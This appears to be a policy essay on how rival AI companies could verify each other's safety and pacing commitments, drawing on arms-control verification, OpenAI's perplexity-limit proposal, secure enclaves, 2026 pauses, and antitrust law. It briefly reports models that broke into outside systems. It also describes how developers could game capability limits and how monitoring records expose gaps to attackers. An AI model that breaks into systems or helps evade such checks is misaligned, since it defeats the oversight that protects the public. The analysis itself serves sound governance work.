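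Competitors learned from Anthropic's announcement that such a model was possible, and within three months OpenAI had its own specialized model, which scored higher on CyberGym. The announcement may have spurred OpenAI on, but OpenAI was already moving fast. It released GPT-5.5 later in April, less than two months after GPT-5.4. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) describes that pace as a sign of how fiercely the companies were competing.

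An unreleased model could change which company is ahead, and by how much. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 11 points, or 1.3 points a month. At that rate, a model that a company had kept to itself for three months could score roughly four points higher than any model on sale. That is more than ten times the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

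Public rankings may also be getting less reliable. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. A company that withholds its best model for that reason will look weaker than it is. Its competitors may then underestimate it, or they may hear rumors and overestimate it, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles.

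How much a review adds to what rivals already know therefore depends mostly on whether it covers unreleased models.

### Likely reactions to what a review reveals

The table sorts the likely reactions by what the companies learn.

| What the companies learn | Likely reaction of the leader | Likely reaction of the follower |
|---|---|---|
| The race is close | Speeds up, and may cut testing | Speeds up, because it has a good chance of taking the lead |
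| The leader is further ahead than the follower thought | Changes little, or takes more time over safety if its lead looks secure | Moves staff and money to catch up, and may loosen its precautions |
| The follower is weaker than the leader feared | Could afford to slow down, but may find other reasons to continue | Can no longer bluff, and may take risks to make up for it |

The strongest evidence is that followers hurry when they discover that a rival is ahead, as Google did in 2022, OpenAI in 2025, and the United States after Sputnik. In each case, though, the news was public and put the follower's leaders under pressure from voters, customers or investors. These cases probably also exaggerate how often followers hurry, because they are famous for their dramatic reactions, and a company that learned it was behind and carried on as before would attract much less attention.

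There is less evidence about how leaders react. The formal models predict that a leader will be more careful once it knows its rival is far behind, but the American government kept going both times it received such news. OpenAI's long preparation of GPT-4 fits the prediction better, although OpenAI may have needed the time regardless of its lead. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead, and this would test the prediction more directly if a review ever showed that the company had such a lead.

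## Whether safety can be shown without showing capability

Companies may rush if they learn they are behind, so the safest review would check a rival's safeguards and restraint without revealing how capable its models are. Arms negotiators face a similar problem, because an inspector looking for banned weapons may also learn how to defeat the permitted ones.

### The transparency–security trade-off

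Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of proving compliance without exposing other secrets. A state can prove that it is complying by giving its rival enough access, so they don't think fear of secret cheating is enough to explain why agreements are rare. States refuse to give that access because it would also expose secrets such as weaknesses in their defenses.

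In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. The monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, which they call the transparency requirement. It also can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned, which they call the security requirement. If transparency requires more access than security allows, no agreement is possible.

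A simplified version of their calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen to two AI developers that have agreed to slow down. The agreement is worth 10 to each. A developer that races secretly for a month uses resources worth 0.5 and has a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough worth 60, so the expected gain is 5.5. It loses the agreement if it makes the breakthrough, which its rival would notice, or if a reviewer catches it first. If the reviewer's chance of catching it is t, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9t), or 1 + 9t. Racing therefore has no expected net benefit if t is at least 50%.

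The reviewer's company also values the agreement at 10, so it will break the agreement if what it learns is worth more than that.

| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of what the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of public models | 5% | 1 |
| Safety cases and incident records | 20% | 4 |
| Training logs | 60% | 12 |
| Everything | 95% | 25 |

Here, the first two levels catch too few cheats and the last two reveal too much. But if the developers found a way to check training logs that cut the value of what the reviewer learned from 12 to 6, they could make an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring reveals nothing useful beyond whether each side is complying, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

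Faster progress makes agreement harder. If the chance of a breakthrough rises from 10% to 15% a month, the reviewer has to catch cheating about 82% of the time, and training logs are no longer enough.

A complete halt may also need closer monitoring than a slowdown, even though a violation would be easier to recognize, as it was under the INF Treaty. Coe and Vaynman point out that cheating on a total ban changes the balance of power more than cheating on a generous limit, so a secret training run during a halt would give the developer that ran it a bigger advantage than one during a slowdown.

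### How severe the trade-off is for AI

Coe and Vaynman apply their theory to three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them so it could keep watch on Germany. The great powers still managed to limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

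These cases show that the trade-off can block agreements in very different circumstances, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes how uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

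Iraq's behavior is also a reason to interpret refusals carefully. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An AI developer might refuse because it is racing, but it might also just want to protect its methods.

The trade-off is worse when the restricted activity is small, quick and easy to disguise, because inspectors then have to look more closely and in more places. Coe and Vaynman compare producing the material for nuclear weapons, which takes large, distinctive plants, with turning that material into bombs, which a state could do at many military bases. Training a frontier model is more like producing the material, since it takes thousands of chips for months, while research on more efficient algorithms is more like making the bombs.

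The risk of a review also depends on what other secrets are kept in the same place. At an AI company, the same staff and code may be responsible for both safety and capability, so it is hard for a reviewer to see one without the other. Unlike hostile states, rival companies in the same country can sign confidentiality agreements and enforce them in court. But a court can't make a reviewer forget what it has learned, and an American company would have much less protection against a leak to a Chinese one.

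### What each kind of evidence gives away

A reviewer might first ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These results show how much damage the model could do if its safeguards failed. They also reveal a good deal about its commercial value, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is probably good at programming. Tests involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons can also leak national security information to the other party, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns.

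Companies can't avoid revealing their models' capabilities by reporting only what the models can't do. A low score is convincing only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, perhaps by giving the model better tools or extra training. The score is then a careful measurement of the model's ability. If a developer shows that its model completes six of the ten steps in a cyberattack but never the seventh, its rival learns that the model is safe for now and also how much of the attack it can already carry out.

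Switching to a safety case based on monitoring and security would hide some information about a model's capabilities, but rivals could still learn from the switch. If a developer has always argued that its models couldn't carry out a serious cyberattack and then starts arguing that its monitors would stop one, a rival can guess that the new model could carry one out.

Monitoring records show which actions a company's systems flagged and how staff responded. They are some of the best evidence of whether safeguards work, because they cover real use as well as tests. But they can also show which research tasks the company gives to AI agents, and an attacker could use them to find gaps in the monitoring.

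Incident reports are harder to interpret without knowing how much the company uses its models. Ten incidents would be alarming in 1,000 agent runs but might be reassuring in 10 million. But a rival given the number of runs would learn how much of the company's work its agents are doing. A company that reports no incidents might have safe models or might not be looking for incidents.

Training logs record when a run started, what data and settings it used, and how quickly the model improved. They are strong evidence about pace but of little use for predicting how the finished model will behave. Sharing them also reveals the most, because a competitor could use them to copy the training method and estimate when the model will be ready.

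Records of computing use, such as how many chips a company ran and for how long, show the maximum possible size of a training run. They reveal the scale of the next model but not its design or safeguards. They also don't capture improvements in efficiency. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks perplexity is a much better guide to pace than computing power alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

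### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed measuring capability openly and using the measurement to set limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea on November 22, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Developers would agree not to go past a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, then set the next limit.

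A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the formula as

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities),

where t is the number of tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average of their natural logarithms is about −1.386. The log-perplexity is therefore 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

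The table gives figures that Pachocki published in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, along with one from Microsoft. The last two columns assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
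| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing these figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph extends past GPT-6.2 to another internal model, so it gives rivals information about unreleased models that they can't get from public rankings.

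Microsoft has already used the figures to compare its own model with OpenAI's. It had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data, and its model splits text into tokens the same way, so the scores are directly comparable. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, as placing MAI-2 Base roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base trailed OpenAI's mathematics model by about 0.06, or three-quarters of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

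### Problems with comparing and checking perplexity

Most companies can't make this comparison yet. The first weakness of the measure that Pachocki lists is that laboratories are hard to compare, because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its internal code, which favors models that are good at similar code.

A model's log-perplexity also depends on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log loss of 80. The one that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while the one that splits it into 80 has a log-perplexity of 1.00 and looks about as weak as GPT-3.5. Suleyman suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models the same score. The companies would still have to agree on test data that none of them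 had used in training.

Pachocki describes three other weaknesses of perplexity. It doesn't measure performance on any task that people directly care about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that floor a small improvement might mean a large jump in ability. Perplexity also doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Teaching a model to reason step by step, for example, can make it far more capable without improving its perplexity.

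The gap after pretraining matters most for a slowdown. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was much more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other measurements but hasn't said which ones.

Outsiders can't check the published figures because the test data is private and OpenAI's unreleased base models are available only inside the company. Microsoft had the data but used it to score its own model, so its result doesn't confirm OpenAI's. thezvi also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it held back only a small amount of data for the test.

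These doubts would matter more if perplexity were used to set a limit. A developer close to the limit would want its models to look worse than they were, and could achieve this by testing an early version or choosing text that its best model predicts unusually poorly. No such limit exists yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

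Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to the idea on November 30, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ." They also say that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI can't solve that problem by publishing its own figures, and no frontier rival had done the same when thezvi wrote. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until December 14, so thezvi thinks that releasing a new measure of its progress then could have exposed it to lawsuits.

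### Information barriers

Weapons scientists have worked for decades on ways to check a warhead without revealing its design. An information barrier does this by putting a computer between the detector and the inspector. The detector measures radiation from a sealed container, the computer compares the reading with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

Some information barriers check for certain attributes, such as more than a given mass of plutonium. Others use template comparison, storing a reading from a warhead that both countries accept as genuine and checking whether later warheads match it. Inspectors have to be sure that the first warhead is real, so they might choose it at random from a deployed missile, because a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its own defense.

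Both countries also have to trust the equipment. The host worries that it will leak secrets, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The United States and Russia worked on such systems with the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built and tested a prototype. No arms control treaty has yet relied on such a system to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

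For AI, the easiest use of template comparison is to check that two copies of a model are the same. A computer can turn a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) into a short fingerprint called a hash. If the model a reviewer tested has the same hash as the model the company releases, the company hasn't swapped them. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so even a harmless update would fail the check. Template comparison also can't show that a new model is within a limit on capability, because a new model isn't supposed to match an old one.

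### A zero-knowledge test for warheads

An information barrier records the secret before hiding it. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to inspect a warhead without recording the secret. Barak, a computer scientist who now works at OpenAI, brought in the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

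In their protocol, the host shines neutrons through the warhead onto a set of detectors. The number that reaches each detector depends on the warhead's design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. The table shows three detectors, with invented numbers and a target total of 1,000.

| Detector | Secret starting count | Total with a genuine warhead | Total with a fake |
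|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 700 + 450 = 1,150 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If they are all about 1,000, the warhead is genuine and the inspector has learned nothing about its design. (Neutron counts vary randomly, so the starting counts have to vary in a matching way, or the totals would contain small clues.)

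The host could still cheat by loading the first detector with 550 to suit the fake. To guard against this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on a warhead already accepted as genuine and which to use on the one under inspection. A host that has prepared one set for a fake has a 50% chance of getting caught in each round, and about a 97% chance over five rounds.

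The original proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016, Glaser, Goldston and colleagues made a version work in the laboratory with patterns of metal cubes instead of warheads. The method is still a form of template comparison, so it can't directly measure whether an AI model is too capable. But it shows that giving more access doesn't have to reveal more information.

### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

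The nearest equivalent for AI is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that can run a program without letting even the computer's owner see or change what is happening inside. Two companies could use one to check a perplexity limit:

1. Both companies examine the testing program and agree that it will report only whether the model is within the limit.
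2. The developer loads its model in encrypted form, and the reviewer loads its own secret test text.
3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test.
4. It releases the answer with a hash of the model and a digital signature confirming which program ran.
5. The reviewer later checks the hash against the model the developer is using.

The developer doesn't see the test text and so can't train on it. The reviewer sees neither the model nor its exact score. Perplexity suits this method because a computer can calculate it without human judgment. A safety test that requires a person to read long conversations would be much harder to keep inside an enclave.

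*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this kind of external evaluation nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for international verification. Baker and colleagues raise the same concern. Some AI chips already include relevant security features, but a government might not trust the supplier, and insecure chips might need replacing. Two American companies could perhaps accept less secure hardware than two hostile governments could, because the companies have fewer resources for tampering with chips and more to fear from the courts.

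Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware. The developer publishes a hash of its model, runs the test itself, and produces a proof that the model with that hash got a score within the limit. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. Researchers have produced such proofs for language models, but generating one still takes far more computation than running the model, so the proofs are impractical for long tests of the largest models.

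Both methods apply only to the model the developer submits, so a company could submit a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between checking a company's declared uses of computing power and checking that it has no large undeclared ones. For the second, they suggest devices that record the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure a data center's power use. If the declared training runs account for only 70% of the power, the reviewer can ask what used the rest.

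Reviewers could check a company's account of its training by rerunning parts of it. Suppose a company divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 20 of them. A reviewer who reruns 100 segments chosen at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the false segments. If the rerun happens on a small secure cluster that both companies trust, the reviewer doesn't need to see the data. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this approach, including how to detect code and data designed to fool the rerun.

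They are cautiously optimistic overall. They found plausible ways to address every technical challenge they identified, but they expect cheaters to be able to get around the chip-based methods and external devices until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Methods that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programs, need much less preparation. An employee could report that a training run had broken the agreed limit without revealing how the model works. How well this works depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

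### Revealing less, or revealing it later

One simpler method companies could use now is a pass/fail report, in which the reviewer says only whether a model meets an agreed standard. This hides the exact score, but only if the reviewer can't keep changing the standard. If a rival knows that a model's log-perplexity is between 0.60 and 1.00, five well-chosen pass/fail tests can narrow that range to a width of about 0.01. The companies should therefore fix the standard and the number of tests in advance.

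A pass/fail report also leaves out problems that nobody thought to test for, and it can still reveal a milestone. If the limit is set at the most anyone has achieved, competitors can infer from a failure that the developer has exceeded it.

A company could also delay disclosure until the information is less valuable. For example, it could publish a hash of its training log today and hand over the log in six months. The reviewer could then check that the company hadn't rewritten the log in the meantime, though not that it was accurate to begin with. The delay protects the company's lead, but it also gives a cheating company six months to race undetected. Delay works best when rivals can still impose a meaningful penalty afterwards, which they may not be able to do if the cheating company makes a decisive breakthrough in those six months.

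Companies could also limit reviews to superseded models. The technology for this already exists, and a leak would do less harm. These reviews can show whether a developer was honest in the past, though not what it is doing now. If its old training logs and incident records match what it told rivals at the time, the rivals have more reason to believe its current statements. But a company that planned to cheat only once, on its most important model, could still build a perfect record first.

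Rivals could also develop the verification tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies research on verification methods and shared protocols as potentially suitable for cooperation. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programs based on voluntary commitments by companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could start by running an enclave test on their retired models and inviting outside experts to try to break it.

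## Whether trust would turn into restraint

Even if two developers could securely check each other's training and confirmed that both were keeping their word, they would still have to choose to slow down, and their investors might object. Between July and November 2026, several frontier developers called for a slower race or announced that they were holding something back, although none of them could inspect the others. Their behavior offers some evidence about whether distrust keeps AI companies racing.

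### The July letter

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter known as "Pacing the Frontier." They warned that capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and said that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later and were not calling for a slowdown now.

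Amodei and Pachocki signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. According to a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signers included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Employees of xAI were notably absent.

The letter committed no company to anything, so rivals had nothing to check. It is more useful as evidence of motives. Its signers, some of whom run the companies involved, described something very close to an assurance problem. But a company gives up much less by asking for tools than by delaying.

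### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did slow down after the Hugging Face incident. It paused training for two weeks in August and introduced new security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Greg Brockman later said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around that time, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

Anthropic announced its own temporary measures on August 31 in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that temporary changes like these were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier."

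In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost."

Competitors had to take OpenAI's word for both pauses, since it didn't sign its agreements with outside assessors until November. Both pauses also followed security failures in OpenAI's own systems, which gave it a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic had a similar reason for its measures in August, because its models had also broken into outside systems. The two companies slowed down within weeks of each other, but they may have been reacting to similar accidents rather than to each other.

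### Amodei's plan and the Accord

Amodei's September plan called for coordination first among companies in democracies and then between governments. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what the companies might agree on. They could set checkpoints at which a model with a certain dangerous ability must meet safety requirements before development continues. They could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they run, or the use of AI to improve AI.

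Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now that models are more informative, he believes even an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Other executives supported the idea in general terms. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed a slowdown provided a handful of organizations couldn't control it, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). Altman said progress should be slower than it could be, but that pacing didn't mean stopping. He also said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, as The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports. A rival could check this if OpenAI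 shared the safety cases with it.

President Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax," according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Two weeks later, his administration brought six companies together to sign the White House Accord, which calls for audits but not for a slower pace. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's complaints about the company, including its remark after the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place." A company that believes this will find it hard to hold back while a rival is close.

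Developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If the count in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is correct, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models despite their calls to slow down.

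These releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise, because pacing in Amodei's sense allows progress to continue. A company might have developed a model more slowly than it could have, but a competitor couldn't tell that from the release date.

METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and found that the performance of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei published his essay during the same period.

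The acceleration may be what worried Amodei, so the finding doesn't make his call insincere. The finding would still alarm a competitor deciding whether to hold back. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drove the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and could show others how to go faster.

### Anthropic's delay

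On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January and would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't ready. It was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

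Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. One partial check is that Anthropic told prospective investors in its October stock market filing that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk under securities law, so Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did move. That risk gave rivals some of the assurance they couldn't get by inspecting Anthropic themselves.

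The faster models are improving, the more progress a six-week delay gives up. Up to April 2026, Epoch AI's index showed models improving by about 1.3 points a month. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about two points, less than the three-point gap that preceded OpenAI's code red. If the pace has since doubled, the delay gives up almost four points, more than that gap. Amodei could therefore be right, in commercial terms, to call the delay substantial. But six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that he thinks could make a large difference to safety.

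When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also bars its researchers from using it to develop future models for the first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one, 14 days of work with the old model would take just under 12 days with the new one, so the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back a little over two days per model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back 10 to 15 days.

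Anthropic decides for itself which projects count as safety work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone is checking compliance or keeping a public record of what researchers do with the new model.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose that day, although they had fallen the week before and index funds had to buy them at the close of trading for unrelated reasons.

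### OpenAI's reply

Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published a statement calling for two kinds of limit. One would cap how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The other would set capability thresholds, like those Pachocki had proposed, that developers could pass only with sufficient safeguards.

OpenAI wants these standards to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It asked every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control. But the statement gives no figure for either limit, sets no timetable and names no enforcement body, so a rival would have nothing specific to verify. OpenAI didn't match Anthropic's delay with a new one.

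### Was distrust the obstacle?

One reading of these events is that the companies had kept racing for reasons other than distrust. They slowed down without inspecting each other once they had their own reasons to, such as a security failure or a model that thieves might steal. Anthropic's position also became less conditional. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. In November, the company delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else. If so, accidents, lawsuits and legislation would do more to slow the race than mutual review.

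The other reading is that the companies took only steps small enough not to require trust. In the earlier example, both developers got 2 from racing and 4 from restraint, one that restrained alone got 0, and one that raced alone got 3. Suppose they consider a delay one-tenth as large, which changes each payoff by one-tenth as much:

| | Rival delays | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 2.2 | 1.8 |
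| Developer races | 2.1 | 2 |

A smaller step requires just as much trust, because the possible gain shrinks along with the possible loss. The developer still has to be more than 2/3 confident in its rival. But suppose the delay also brings a benefit of 0.2 that doesn't depend on the rival, such as better protection against theft. Delaying is then worth 2.4 if the rival delays and 2 if it races, so the developer loses nothing by delaying even if it is certain its rival will race. For full restraint, the same benefit would lower the required confidence only from 2/3 to 3/5.

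Altman's comments in November fit this second reading. When an interviewer asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," and blamed a "race dynamic in the fog of war." OpenAI has a commercial interest in casting doubt on a rival the day before its stock market debut, but Altman described the ignorance as mutual.

The second reading seems more plausible for large slowdowns, because the steps the companies took in 2026 were short and mostly useful to them anyway. The evidence doesn't show that better information would have led to larger steps. The companies copied each other's promises more readily than each other's delays. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, but no company clearly slowed its training because a competitor had.

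Anthropic could test the two readings by offering to extend its delay for as long as a rival verifiably delayed too. If nobody accepted even with good verification available, distrust probably wasn't the main obstacle. But such an offer could create legal problems for both companies.

### Safety findings and pace in competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason," which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group.

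Companies that exchange safety findings can each still decide what to build and when to release it, but a promise to slow down together restricts what they supply. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view a joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a collective decision to slow development.

Felstead ranks several versions of a pause by legal risk. The table adds the simple exchange of safety findings, based on Holland & Knight's distinction.

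| Arrangement | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share safety findings but set their own pace | Courts would probably weigh benefits against harms |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Riskier, because one company's failed test limits another's output |
| Companies agree with each other to pause | May be illegal per se |
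| A statute requires them to stop at a set threshold | Little risk, because they are obeying the law |

Felstead observes that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating make a joint pause effective, but also help prove that the companies had an agreement. In a mutual safety review, two companies could therefore exchange the same documents with little legal risk if each set its own pace, but with much more if they were checking a promise to slow down.

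Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1978, an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, and the court rejected that defense. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside the industry. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it might have to pay triple damages. A promise from federal officials not to sue wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

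The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives certain joint research some antitrust protection, though Holland & Knight considers it only partial. An article in Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance confirming that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop at certain thresholds, but he considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

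### The exemption the companies want

Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for "certain kinds of safety conversations." How narrow it would be depends on what counts as safety. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as allowing competing labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond sharing test results.

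OpenAI says publicly that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need a waiver. But Infobae, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI had recently asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break antitrust law. The statement and the question are consistent if the talks were only about safety and the question was about the pace of development.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower exemption. Asianet Newsable reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. In September, the proposal was part of an annual defense bill. It could help rivals exchange incident reports and some test results, but it wouldn't allow them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

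### The cartel objection

Critics suspect that the companies want permission to compete less. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that racing is expensive, that OpenAI and xAI are losing money, and that pacing would let the leaders spend less on training without fear of newcomers overtaking them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have also worried that an exemption could strengthen the largest developers.

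The American Conservative compares the plan to the old US railroad cartels, which lobbied for laws requiring railroads to publish their rates. Published rates exposed any member that secretly undercut the others, which helped the cartels keep prices high. The magazine sees the same purpose in Amodei's wish to verify each company's commitments. This comparison is a serious problem for supporters of mutual review, because inspections that let rivals trust each other to slow down could also help them enforce a cartel.

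New rules could protect the leading developers even without an agreement between them. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic can easily afford a mandatory wait after raising $81 billion from its stock market listing, while a challenger would have to wait with a fraction of the money. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, expects the incumbents to write the rules and then shut others out.

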